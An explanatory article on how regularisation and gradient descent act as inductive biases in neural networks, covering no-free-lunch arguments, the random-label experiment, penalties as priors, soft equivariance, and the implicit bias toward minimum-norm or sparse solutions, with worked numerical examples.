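# Regularisation as inductive bias: how neural networks come to prefer some hypotheses over others

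## What is inductive bias, and why does every learner need one?

The inductive bias of a learning method is whatever leads it to one rule rather than another when both fit its examples equally well. Any method that predicts new cases has such a bias, because many rules always fit a finite set of examples. Regularisation is a family of techniques that engineers use to steer that choice, usually towards rules that are simple in some stated sense. Many neural networks are large enough to memorise their examples, yet they often predict new cases well, and researchers still disagree about why.

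### How a network learns

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear operation to them, and the last layer gives the prediction, such as "frog". The arrangement of layers and connections is the network's architecture. For a given architecture, each setting of the weights gives one function from inputs to outputs, called a hypothesis. Training is a search through these settings for a good hypothesis.

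The search needs a score. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct labels on the training examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps: it starts from random weights, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, writes one step as

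θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η∇L(θₜ₋₁),

where θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss and η for the step size. Computing the gradient over a whole dataset is slow, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates it at each step from a small random batch of examples. Adam, a popular variant, keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and of their squares, and uses them to give every weight its own step size.

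Training error is the share of training examples that the trained network gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong on examples kept out of training, and it measures generalisation, meaning performance on new data. A network overfits when its training error is low and its test error is much higher. It underfits when it cannot fit even the training examples. Networks in practical use are often overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than they need to fit every training example exactly, so one would expect them to overfit. Many settings of their weights bring the training error to zero. Vardi notes that most of these settings generalise badly, but that training somehow tends to find ones that generalise well.

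### Mitchell's argument

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that every learner needs a bias. By a bias he meant anything, apart from agreement with the examples, that leads a learner to pick one general rule and not another, as Gordon and desJardins recount in a 1995 survey. A learner without one can only keep a list of every function that agrees with its examples and strike out a function when a new example contradicts it. It has no reason to prefer any of the functions that remain.

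Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, have a small example that shows what happens to it. A bowl of oatmeal is a string of three bits, one each for temperature, colour and smell, so there are eight possible bowls. A function labels each of the eight as tasty or not, which makes 2⁸ = 256 functions. Suppose someone has tried six bowls (000, 001, 010, 100, 011 and 101) and disliked them all. Four of the 256 functions agree with that record:

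| Rule | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|
| No bowl is tasty | not tasty | not tasty |
| Only 111 is tasty | not tasty | tasty |
| Only 110 is tasty | tasty | not tasty |
| A bowl is tasty when its first two bits are both 1 | tasty | tasty |

For each of the two untried bowls, two functions label it tasty and two do not. Tasting a seventh bowl does not settle the eighth. If 110 turns out to be tasty, two functions remain, and they differ on 111. The learner can only repeat the labels it already has. After six bad bowls, most people would bet on the top rule. That bet is a bias, since the six bowls are just as consistent with the bottom rule.

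The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, extend this tie to every learning problem of the kind. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove a version by counting. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible labels, and the learner sees the labels of m inputs. Exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions agree with what it has seen. At any unseen input, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these functions, or 1/k of them, give each label. If every function is equally probable, no use of the training data beats guessing on the unseen inputs, and all learning algorithms have the same expected error there (one half, with two labels). An algorithm that beats chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others. The result depends on the assumption that every function is equally probable, and *The No Free Lunch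 Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) disputes that this holds even roughly for real problems.

Ebtekar and colleagues use the same count to rule out past experience as the source of a learner's first preference, treating each past problem as one observation and the next problem as the unseen input. They also give a toy model of evolution. An unlimited population of creatures faces one whole number from 0 to 18 each day. Each creature is born with a fixed function that maps every number in that range to a number in the same range, and it survives only if the function returns the number it was given. After three days, with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all survivors have functions that are correct on those three. On the fourth day a new number comes up. If the first generation contained all functions in equal proportion, one survivor in nineteen passes, which is chance. If functions that a simple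 circuit can compute were more common at the start, more survivors pass. Selection can only sharpen a bias that the population already has.

### Ruling out and ranking

A restriction bias removes some hypotheses altogether. A soft bias, also called a preference bias, keeps them all and ranks them.

The convolutional network, an architecture for images, is the standard example of a restriction. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, derives it from a fully connected network, where every unit in a layer receives every output of the layer before. The first step removes connections until each unit receives only a small patch of the image. The second makes units at different positions share the same weights. The layer then applies one small pattern detector across the whole image, so when an object moves, the detector's response moves with it. Whatever its weights,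 this layer cannot detect one pattern in the top left corner and a different one in the bottom right.

The soft version keeps the fully connected network and adds a penalty to the loss. The penalty grows with the size of each weight that a convolutional network would lack, and with the difference between any two weights that it would share. The network can still represent every function it could before, but the functions least like a convolution get the largest penalties. Wilson prefers this because a hard restriction may exclude the true function, since an image dataset may respect the symmetry only approximately.

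The restricted class also has to suit the problem, and being small is not enough. Ebtekar and colleagues return to the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19, and to the three observations f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The function f(x) = x fits them. So does x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), which gives 9 at x = 0 where the straight line gives 0. There are 361 straight lines, and it is easy to write down a class of 361 cubics that contains the second function but not the first. A learner confined to the lines does well if the true function is a line and badly if it is one of those cubics, and the reverse holds for a learner confined to the cubics.

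### What regularisation is

Textbooks define regularisation either by its purpose or by its mechanism. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's *Deep Learning* (2016) defines it by purpose, as any change to a learning algorithm intended to lower its error on new data but not its training error. Classical statistical learning theory defines it by mechanism. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) summarises the standard textbook account, in which the learner gives up some fit for simplicity by picking the hypothesis with the smallest sum of training error and a penalty that is larger for hypotheses from more flexible classes.

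The purpose-based definition is much broader. It covers dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples, even though neither adds a penalty to the loss. Awkwardly, it also includes tricks that were meant to help but do nothing, and excludes features of training that help by accident.

Researchers distinguish between explicit and implicit regularisation in neural networks. Explicit regularisation is a term, constraint or procedure that someone adds to training to favour some hypotheses. Implicit regularisation is a preference that arises from the optimiser, its settings or the architecture, with no penalty added. Networks often generalise well without any explicit regulariser, and Vardi reports the common belief that gradient-based training itself favours solutions that generalise. Early stopping,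 which halts training before the network has fitted everything, is often classed as implicit, even though someone has to decide to do it.

*Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* describes regularisation as a tie-breaker that favours the least complex solution when infinitely many agree with the data. Regularisation is therefore one of several sources of inductive bias in Mitchell's sense. The architecture is another, as the convolutional network shows. The data are a third, because choosing how to encode the inputs, or which altered copies to add, makes some functions easier to reach than others. The optimiser is also a source, since two optimisers can start from the same weights, fit the same examples perfectly and stop at different functions.

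### The random-label experiment

For years, the usual explanation for why networks generalise was that their capacity is limited. Capacity measures how flexibly a class of functions can fit arbitrary data. By the central theorem of the classical theory, if a class's capacity is small relative to the number of examples, then with high probability every function in the class has a training error close to its true error. A network with a million weights does not seem to have small capacity, but SGD might reach only a small part of what the architecture can express. The network's *effective* capacity would then be low, and the theorem would still apply.

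Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, found a simple way to check. They replaced every training label in standard image datasets with one drawn at random, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane", and left the architecture, the optimiser and its settings unchanged. The random labels had no relation to the images, so test accuracy could be no better than chance. The experiment tested whether training would stall or at least slow down badly, as one would expect.

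It did neither. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, a small version of the convolutional network Inception fitted all 50,000 random labels. It has 1,649,402 weights, about 33 for each training image. The other networks did nearly as well. These are the accuracies in per cent, with data augmentation and weight decay (shrinking every weight a little at each step) both switched off:

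| Network | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Zhang and colleagues trained a full-size Inception on ImageNet with random labels, using about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Without any retuning, it fitted 95.20% of the random labels, but its test accuracy was 0.11%. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. Networks still fitted the training data perfectly when the researchers replaced the images with random noise. When the researchers corrupted only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of bad labels.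 The networks were learning whatever pattern remained and memorising the rest.

Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why this is so damaging to the capacity account. If the functions that SGD can reach formed a small class, training error and true error would have to be close, even on random labels. With ten classes, true error on random labels is 90%, so training error would have to be near 90% too. Training error was zero, so the reachable class is not small. Yet the same network, trained the same way, classifies 85.75% of new images correctly when the labels are real.

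The same difficulty shows up in the formal measures. Rademacher complexity, for example, is the average, over random signs σᵢ = ±1, of the best score (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) that any function h in the class can reach on the n training inputs. This is nearly the random-label test written as a formula. A class that can match every assignment of signs has a Rademacher complexity of about 1, and a bound based on that value does not limit the gap between training and test error.

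Zhang and colleagues also proved that memorising takes surprisingly few weights. A two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct points with d coordinates each. The construction uses d weights to project the points onto a line so that no two coincide. It then places n hinges along the line, one just before each point. A hinge is a unit whose output is zero up to a threshold and rises steadily after it. Only the first hinge affects the first point, so its output weight can set that point's value exactly. Only the first two hinges affect the second point, so the second output weight can correct for the first hinge's effect there, and so on down the line. For the CIFAR-10 images, which the researchers cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this comes to 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the small Inception has.

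All four networks reached at least 99.8% training accuracy on the true labels, but their test accuracy ranged from 50.51% to 85.75%. Fit to the training data cannot explain this 35-point spread. The networks learned different functions among the many that fit the data, and some were much better than others. Explicit regularisers weren't responsible either, since they were off in all of these runs.

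The paper had a large effect. A forum post from 2026, *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, recalls that people at the time hoped to find the sense in which trained networks are simple and derive useful guarantees from it. Its writer admits that the title exaggerates. No complexity measure that depends only on the class of functions and the training procedure can explain the result, because both were identical in the two conditions. Measures that take account of the data or of the particular function that training finds could still do so. Wilson goes further and argues that generalisation never needed rethinking, because some bounds decades older than the experiment already weight hypotheses by a prior preference and do not penalise a class for being able to fit noise. The 2021 republication by Zhang and colleagues added a survey of later work, much of which tries to identify the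 preference that the training algorithm itself supplies.

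## How does a penalty express a preference between hypotheses?

An explicit penalty is the easiest inductive bias to study, because someone has written it down as a formula. Training then minimises

loss(θ) + λ · penalty(θ),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The L2 penalty is the sum of the squared weights, which is the square of their L2 norm. The L1 penalty is the sum of their absolute values. Both formulas measure weights and neither mentions hypotheses. Probability theory connects the two.

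### From penalty to prior

Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, start from Bayes' theorem. Before seeing any data, choose a probability distribution over the weights, called the prior, p(θ). Next choose a likelihood, p(D | θ), which is the probability of the training labels D if the weights are θ. The theorem combines them into the posterior, the probability of the weights given the data:

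p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D).

The denominator does not depend on θ, so the most probable weights are the ones that maximise p(D | θ) p(θ). Choosing them is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without moving the maximum, and a change of sign turns the maximum into a minimum:

θ_MAP = the θ that minimises −log p(D | θ) − log p(θ).

The first term measures fit to the data and the second depends only on the weights, so this is already a loss plus a penalty.

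To get the familiar loss, suppose that each target yᵢ equals the network's output f(xᵢ) plus independent Gaussian noise with variance σ². The likelihood of the dataset is then a product of Gaussian densities, and

−log p(D | θ) = (1/2σ²) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + constant,

which is the squared error. For a classifier that outputs a probability for each class, the same step gives the cross-entropy loss, the sum over examples of minus the log probability of the correct class.

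The penalty comes from the prior in the same way. If each weight independently has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance s², then −log p(θ) = (1/2s²) Σⱼ wⱼ² + constant. Adding the two terms and multiplying by 2σ² gives

Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + (σ²/s²) Σⱼ wⱼ².

This is squared error with an L2 penalty, where λ = σ²/s². The penalty is stronger when the data are noisier or when we more firmly expect the weights to be small, and it approaches zero as the prior widens. The Laplace prior has a density proportional to exp(−|w|/b), with a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Its negative logarithm is |w|/b, up to a constant, so the same steps give an L1 penalty with λ = 2σ²/b.

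The equivalence concerns the minimum of this objective, and it breaks down for AdamW, a variant of Adam that shrinks the weights in a step separate from the loss. MAP is only one way to use a posterior. A full Bayesian prediction averages the outputs of all settings of the weights, each in proportion to its posterior probability. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that averaging helps most when many different functions fit the data well, as is usually the case for a neural network.

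### Two weights and one training point

A model with two weights is small enough to solve by hand. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is the input (1, 2) with target 5. Every pair of weights with

w₁ + 2w₂ = 5

fits perfectly. These pairs form a line in the plane of weights, and the loss is zero all along it.

On the line, w₁ = 5 − 2w₂, so the squared L2 norm w₁² + w₂² equals 5w₂² − 20w₂ + 25. This is smallest at w₂ = 2, which gives the weights (1, 2). The L1 norm is |5 − 2w₂| + |w₂|. It equals 5 − w₂ between w₂ = 0 and w₂ = 2.5, where it falls as w₂ increases, and 3w₂ − 5 beyond 2.5, where it rises. Its minimum is therefore at w₂ = 2.5, which gives the weights (0, 2.5).

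| Weights | Squared L2 norm | L1 norm | Prediction at (1, 2) | Prediction at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| (0, 2.5) | 6.25 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 |
| (5, 0) | 25 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

All three rows fit the training example equally well, but they predict 1, 0 and 5 at the new input (1, 0). Only the choice of norm determines which one is preferred.

A penalty of ordinary strength also worsens the fit. With squared error, the L2 penalty moves the solution to (1, 2) · 5/(5 + λ), and the L1 penalty moves it to (0, 2.5 − λ/8) as long as λ is below 20. At λ = 1, the predictions for the training input are 4.17 and 4.75 instead of 5. As λ shrinks towards zero, both solutions approach the line at the two points in the table, so a very weak penalty in effect only chooses among perfect fits.

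### Why L1 sets weights to zero

At any point on the line where both weights are positive, lowering w₁ by a small amount δ and raising w₂ by δ/2 keeps the fit perfect. This changes the L1 norm by −δ + δ/2 = −δ/2, however small w₁ already is. The norm therefore keeps falling until w₁ reaches zero.

Reducing w₁ by a small amount δ while increasing w₂ by δ/2 changes the squared L2 norm by about −2w₁δ + w₂δ. The first term is the reduction from shrinking w₁, and it fades as w₁ gets small. The trade stops lowering the norm when w₂ = 2w₁, with both weights still in use. An L2 penalty has almost no slope near zero, so it barely pulls on a weight that is already small. The slope of an L1 penalty is the same for weights of every size.

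L1 and L2 penalties affect weak and strong signals differently. Suppose the data alone would set a single weight w to a, with loss ½(w − a)². Adding the L2 penalty (λ/2)w² gives w = a/(1 + λ), which shrinks every signal by the same proportion. Adding the L1 penalty λ|w| instead subtracts λ from the size of a, or gives exactly zero if that size is less than λ. With λ = 0.5, a weak signal of 0.3 becomes 0.2 under L2 and 0 under L1, while a strong signal of 4 becomes 2.67 under L2 and 3.5 under L1. L1 therefore suits problems where a few inputs matter a lot and most do not matter, while L2 suits problems where many inputs each matter a little.

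The zeros depend on MAP estimation as well as the Laplace prior. A weight drawn from a Laplace distribution is almost never exactly zero. In the two-weight example with b = 1 and no noise, the posterior peaks at (0, 2.5), but its mean is about (1.06, 1.97), which is close to the L2 answer. For the input (1, 0), a full Bayesian prediction would be about 1.06, whereas the MAP prediction is 0.

### The same penalty on a different set of functions

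A prior over weights affects predictions only through the functions that those weights produce. Suppose the first input in the example was a length in centimetres, and someone records it in millimetres instead. The training input becomes (10, 2) and the new input becomes (10, 0). The model can still represent the same functions, but the smallest L2 norm now gives weights of about (0.48, 0.10), and the prediction for the new input rises from 1 to 4.81. The smallest L1 norm gives (0.5, 0), and its prediction rises from 0 to 5. The formula for the penalty has not changed, but the same weight on length now gives a function that is ten times as steep. Keeping the old preference would require a prior on that weight that is ten times narrower.

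A further problem with non-linear models is that the most probable parameters may not give the most probable function. Qiu and colleagues found this when they fitted a curve made of two bumps whose heights were exp(θ_L) and exp(θ_R), with Gaussian priors on both parameters. The exponential stretches the parameter scale unevenly, which changes the probability density, so its peak can move. Rewriting a model with a suitable change of scale can make any chosen parameter setting the most probable one.

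Qiu and colleagues therefore tried to find the most probable function directly, which adds a correction term for the stretching. This lowered test error on an artificial regression problem whose true prior they knew. The exact version fails for most neural networks because hidden units can swap places without changing the function, and this symmetry produces settings with infinite density whatever the data. An approximation that avoids the problem beat the ordinary penalty on seven of eight small regression datasets. On images the gain nearly vanished. A network trained first on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10 reached 96.4% accuracy, against 96.3% with the ordinary penalty. The researchers suggest that the correction helps little unless the prior is already good. They also doubt that dependence on the parametrisation is a serious practical fault, since people developed today's training methods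 around the standard parametrisations.

A penalty can also express a preference about the network's outputs. *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks* (Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) keeps the L2 term and adds a penalty on the outputs at a chosen set of extra inputs, which pulls the predictions there towards zero. This makes the network less confident far from the training data, a preference that is hard to state as a rule about the size of weights. The method was nearly perfect at detecting images from outside the training classes.

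### A polynomial whose penalty grows with order

Wilson and Izmailov consider whether to fit a straight line, a cubic, or a polynomial of order 10,000 to a monthly record of airline passengers. They choose the largest model because the true curve is surely not a line or a cubic, though most audiences choose a smaller one for fear of overfitting. Their choice makes sense only with a good prior on the coefficients. They distinguish a model's support, which is the set of datasets it could produce, from its inductive biases, which are how probable it makes each of those datasets. The number of parameters does not determine the prior or the inductive biases.

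A uniform L2 penalty is a poor prior for a large polynomial. If w₁ in the two-weight example is an intercept and w₂ is a slope, the training example is a point on a line, with y = 5 at x = 2. L2 made the slope twice as large as the intercept because its input was twice as large. In a polynomial of order 15, the input that multiplies the j-th coefficient is 2ʲ, so the smallest-norm solution makes that coefficient proportional to 2ʲ. The fifteenth-order term then supplies 3.75 of the 5 units at x = 2, and the curve predicts about 1,970 at x = 3. If the penalty instead multiplies the j-th squared coefficient by 16ʲ, the curve still passes through the training point but predicts 6 at x = 3.

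Wilson builds a running example on this idea. The model is f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼxʲ, and training minimises

−log p(y | f(x)) + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1.

Under the prior, coefficient j has variance 1/(2γʲ). With γ = 2, which Wilson uses for a polynomial of order 150, the standard deviation is 0.71 for the constant term and 0.022 for the tenth-order term. If the data lie on a straight line, many settings of the coefficients fit them perfectly, but the line has the smallest penalty. The higher terms are used only when the lower ones cannot fit the data. The same polynomial can also fit pure noise, which matters for the later question of why simplicity helps.

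Wilson compared a polynomial of this kind, a 15th-order one with the penalty Σⱼ 0.01²j²wⱼ², with a 2nd-order polynomial and a 15th-order polynomial without a penalty. This penalty rises much more slowly with order than γʲ does. The data came from a 2nd-order polynomial, a 15th-order polynomial or a cosine, with between 10 and 100 training points, and Wilson repeated each fit on 100 fresh datasets. The penalised polynomial did as well as or better than both others on all three problems at every sample size. With little data it kept up with the 2nd-order model, which was too simple to overfit, and it had the flexibility that the 2nd-order model lacks on the harder curves.

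The comparison did not include a 15th-order polynomial with a uniform L2 penalty, so it does not show how much of the gain came from making the penalty rise with order. For that contrast, Wilson uses a result from Christopher Bishop's *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006), which compares polynomials by their marginal likelihood, the probability that a model would generate the observed data with weights drawn from the prior. An intermediate order scores highest, and Bishop takes this as support for the usual advice against large models. Wilson calls the result an artefact of a bad prior, because Bishop's prior has the same width for every coefficient and a high-order polynomial drawn from it rarely looks like real data.

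An older experiment supports Wilson. In *Occam's Razor*, Rasmussen and Ghahramani fitted sums of sine and cosine waves to 24 noisy points from a step function. With equal prior widths for all frequencies, the marginal likelihood peaked at about six frequencies, and random functions drawn from larger models were mostly high-frequency wiggle. They then made the penalty on frequency d proportional to d³. Once the model was large enough, adding more frequencies left the marginal likelihood flat and hardly changed the predictions. The first six-frequency model had confidently predicted a dip that the step function doesn't have, in a gap between the data points. The larger models with the rising penalty gave more reasonable error bars.

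The exponent determines how smooth the functions are. In the limit of many frequencies, an exponent of 2 gives curves as jagged as Brownian motion, and exponents above 3 give smooth curves. For a model with 200 frequencies, the marginal likelihood was highest at an exponent of about 3. Occam's razor still applied, but to the complexity of the functions the prior favours rather than the number of weights.

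*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* applies the idea to neural networks by combining GoogLeNet, a small convolutional network that does well on small image datasets, with ViT-B/16, a much larger transformer that does better on ImageNet. The combined model's output is c times the transformer's output plus (1 − c) times GoogLeNet's, and a penalty λc² favours GoogLeNet unless the transformer fits the data well enough to outweigh the penalty. On ImageNet the combined model scored 81.09%, against 69.78% for GoogLeNet and 81.07% for the transformer. On CIFAR-10 it scored 93.86%, against 93.84% for GoogLeNet and 72.02% for the transformer. On CIFAR-100 it scored 71.99%, below GoogLeNet's 75.16%, so a soft preference for the better model did not always recover that model's full accuracy.

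### Turning a hard constraint into a soft one

A penalty can also loosen a hard constraint, such as the weight sharing in a convolutional network. In the two-weight model, if the weights must be equal, both must be 5/3 to fit the training point. A softer version writes the weights as w₁ = a + b₁ and w₂ = a + b₂, where a is the shared part and the b's are individual departures from it. If a has a prior variance of 100 and each b has a prior variance of 1, the most probable weights that fit the point are (1.663, 1.669), which is almost the tied solution. If a second training example has input (1, 0) and target 1, only the weights (1, 2) fit both examples. The soft model can reach them with a larger penalty, but the tied model can't because the two weights differ.

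Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, apply this to whole layers. A function is equivariant to a transformation, such as a rotation, if transforming its input has the same effect as transforming its output. Some networks guarantee this by restricting each layer's weight matrix to the matrices that respect the symmetry. A residual pathway prior replaces that matrix by a sum A + B, where A obeys the restriction and B is free. Both have Gaussian priors, and the prior on A is usually much wider. *Regularizing Towards Soft Equivariance Under Mixed Symmetries* (2023) gives the resulting penalty as two L2 terms,

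‖A‖²/(2σ_a²) + ‖B‖²/(2σ_b²), with σ_b much smaller than σ_a

In their main tests, Finzi and colleagues set the prior variance of the symmetric weights, σ_a², to 100,000 and that of the free weights, σ_b², to 1. Leaving out the bias weights, this penalised a free weight 100,000 times as heavily as a symmetric one of the same size, so the free part explains only what the symmetric part cannot. Even equal variances favour symmetry, because the free part, B, can also represent symmetric matrices, which therefore receive prior probability from both parts.

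The researchers compared this network with a strictly equivariant one and with an ordinary fully connected one. One task was to predict the moment of inertia of five point masses, and the other was to predict the motion of a double pendulum with springs. They ran each comparison ten times under three conditions:

- When the symmetry was exact, the soft network did nearly as well as the strict one.
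- When it was approximate, because they had added wind to the pendulum or a term that singled out the vertical axis to the inertia task, the soft network beat both others.
- When the built-in symmetry was wrong, the strict network failed and the soft one did about as well as the fully connected one. For the pendulum, the wrong symmetry was rotation about every axis, although gravity singles out the vertical.

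The results depended little on the exact variances, as long as σ_a was large enough for the symmetric part to fit the data. Training also adjusted the degree of symmetry. Networks that learned the altered inertia task ended up much less equivariant than those that learned the original one.

A second test used convolution as the constraint. The researchers took an image dataset, where convolution helps, and four tables of numbers that they reshaped into fake images, where it has no reason to. The figures are averages over ten runs, and lower is better:

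| Task | Fully connected | Soft convolution | Strict convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (error, %) | 37.61 | 12.62 | 12.03 |
| Energy (squared error) | 0.39 | 0.73 | 1.34 |
| Fertility (squared error) | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.076 |
| Pendulum (squared error) | 4.65 | 4.25 | 4.63 |
| Wine (squared error) | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

The clearest result is on images, where the change of prior cut the error by two thirds even though the soft network can represent everything the fully connected one can. On the tabular data, the soft network's results mostly fell between those of the other two, and many of the gaps are no larger than the variation between runs.

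In simulated robot control, Finzi and colleagues found that the soft constraint usually sped up learning but made training unstable on the most complex body, a humanoid. In predicting how the robot would move, the soft network had lower error than a fully connected one for a swimmer (2.75% against 3.9% over 100 steps) but higher error for a four-legged "ant" (20% against 16%). Training took about three times as long. Someone also had to work out how each number in the robot's state changes under a reflection or rotation, which Finzi and colleagues describe as error-prone.

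*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) uses a variant that penalises the size of the free pathway's output, β · E‖f_free(x)‖², rather than its weights. As β tends to infinity, the model becomes strictly equivariant, and at β = 0 the free pathway is unpenalised. Rescaling the pathway's weights without changing its output does not change the penalty, so this version avoids the centimetre-and-millimetre problem.

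## Which solution does gradient descent choose when many fit the data?

In the two-weight example, a vanishingly weak L2 penalty led to the weights (1, 2), and an equally weak L1 penalty led to (0, 2.5). Gradient descent with no penalty can reach either pair, depending on how the weights are parameterised and where training starts.

### Least squares from a zero start

Take a linear model that predicts w·x, the sum of each weight times its input, with the loss ½Σᵢ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)². Its gradient is

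Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ,

which is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Each step therefore adds some combination of the training inputs to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they are such a combination at every later step too. Suppose training reaches zero loss at w*. Any other interpolating solution has the form w* + v, where v leaves every training prediction unchanged, so v·xᵢ = 0 for every i. Since w* is a combination of the xᵢ, v is also perpendicular to w*, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

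‖w* + v‖² = ‖w*‖² + ‖v‖².

So w* has the smallest L2 norm of all the interpolating solutions.

In the two-weight example, the only training input is (1, 2), so weights that start at zero remain multiples of (1, 2). The only multiple that predicts 5 is (1, 2) itself. With a step size of 0.1, the weights move to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75), and each step halves the remaining error.

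Starting at zero matters because, as Vardi notes, training ends at the interpolating solution nearest to its starting point in L2 distance. From (3, 0) it ends at (3.4, 0.8), which predicts 3.4 at the new input (1, 0), whereas the solution reached from zero, (1, 2), predicts 1. Getting a small norm without an explicit penalty is useful because a small norm limits capacity. In *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning*, Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues (2023) give the capacity of linear classifiers with L2 norm at most B as B² on normalised data, regardless of the number of weights.

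### The same model with squared weights

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, kept the linear model but wrote each weight as a difference of two squares, wⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ², and ran gradient descent on the u's and v's. The model can still represent the same functions, since every real number is a difference of two squares. All the u's and v's start at the same value α, so w starts at 0 for any α.

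By the chain rule, the gradient for uⱼ is 2uⱼ times the gradient for wⱼ, and the gradient for vⱼ is −2vⱼ times it. Each u and v therefore grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size, which makes its path exponential. In the limit of very small steps, which researchers call gradient flow, a single training input x leads to

wⱼ = 2α² sinh(s xⱼ), where sinh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/2.

Here s is one number, shared by all the weights, that moves away from zero until the model fits. For small z, sinh(z) is about z, so the weights stay proportional to the inputs, as in ordinary least squares. For large z it grows exponentially, and a weight whose input is 2 runs far ahead of one whose input is 1. If α is small, s has to become large before the prediction reaches 5. The formula gives these endpoints for the two-weight example:

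| Starting value α | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.999 | 2.001 |
| 1 | 0.925 | 2.038 |
| 0.1 | 0.155 | 2.422 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 2.492 |

Gradient descent reaches the smallest-L2 solution when the initial weights are large, and ends close to the smallest-L1 solution, (0, 2.5), when they are small. The data, the loss, the set of possible functions and the function at the start of training are the same in all four rows.

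Woodworth and colleagues proved a general version. If gradient flow on this model reaches zero loss on any number of examples, it ends at the interpolating solution that minimises

Q(w) = α² Σⱼ q(wⱼ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

Near zero, q(z) is about z²/4, like an L2 penalty. For large |z| it grows like |z| log|z|, which is nearly linear, so Q ranks solutions by their L1 norm as α shrinks to zero. The implicit preference in this model can therefore be written as a formula, just as a penalty can.

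Woodworth and colleagues showed that the formula is equivalent to measuring how far u and v must move from their starting values only at the two extremes of α. The difference is clearer in a deeper model, wⱼ = uⱼᴰ − vⱼᴰ. A weak explicit L2 penalty on u and v would then favour a small sum of |wⱼ|^(2/D), a stronger push towards zeros than L1 for any D above 2, but gradient flow from a tiny start still favours a small L1 norm at every depth. At D = 2, some problems need an exponentially small α to come close to the L1 solution, while from D = 3 a polynomially small α is enough.

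If only r of d inputs determine the answer, the smallest-L1 solution needs on the order of r log d examples to generalise, while the smallest-L2 solution needs on the order of d.

### Rich and lazy training

With α = 3, training moves u₂ only from 3 to 3.17. With α = 0.01, it moves u₂ from 0.01 to 1.58, about 158 times its starting value. Researchers call the first kind of training lazy and the second rich.

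In lazy training the weights barely change relative to their starting size, so the network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights θ₀:

f(θ) ≈ f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

In the kernel regime, a network behaves like a linear model whose features are the gradients of the output with respect to each weight. The features stay fixed, so the least-squares argument applies and training ends at the minimum-norm solution for those features. In rich training, the features change as the network learns, and gradient descent can have a preference that no fixed set of features would produce, such as one for solutions with a small L1 norm.

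Whether a network trains lazily depends on both the size of its starting weights and its width. Woodworth and colleagues found that, for wide products of two matrices, the switch to lazy training depends on the size of the starting output multiplied by the square root of the width. A wide enough network can therefore train lazily even when its starting output is close to zero.

They also tested real networks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 5,000 units and multiplied the standard starting weights by α. Every run reached 100% training accuracy. Test error was about 1.4% for α up to 2 and about 2.4% for α of 50 or more. Training only the output layer, on top of a fixed random hidden layer, gave 2.7%, so the lazy network did only slightly better than a linear model on random features. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 showed a similar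 pattern.

In a network with a single input and 10,000 hidden units, small initial weights led to learned curves that joined the training points with nearly straight segments, while large ones led to smooth curves that resembled cubic splines.

A network that starts very near zero learns slowly at first, though, because the gradient vanishes at zero. In these experiments the standard starting scale, α = 1, was just outside the lazy regime, and it still gave good test error and easy training.

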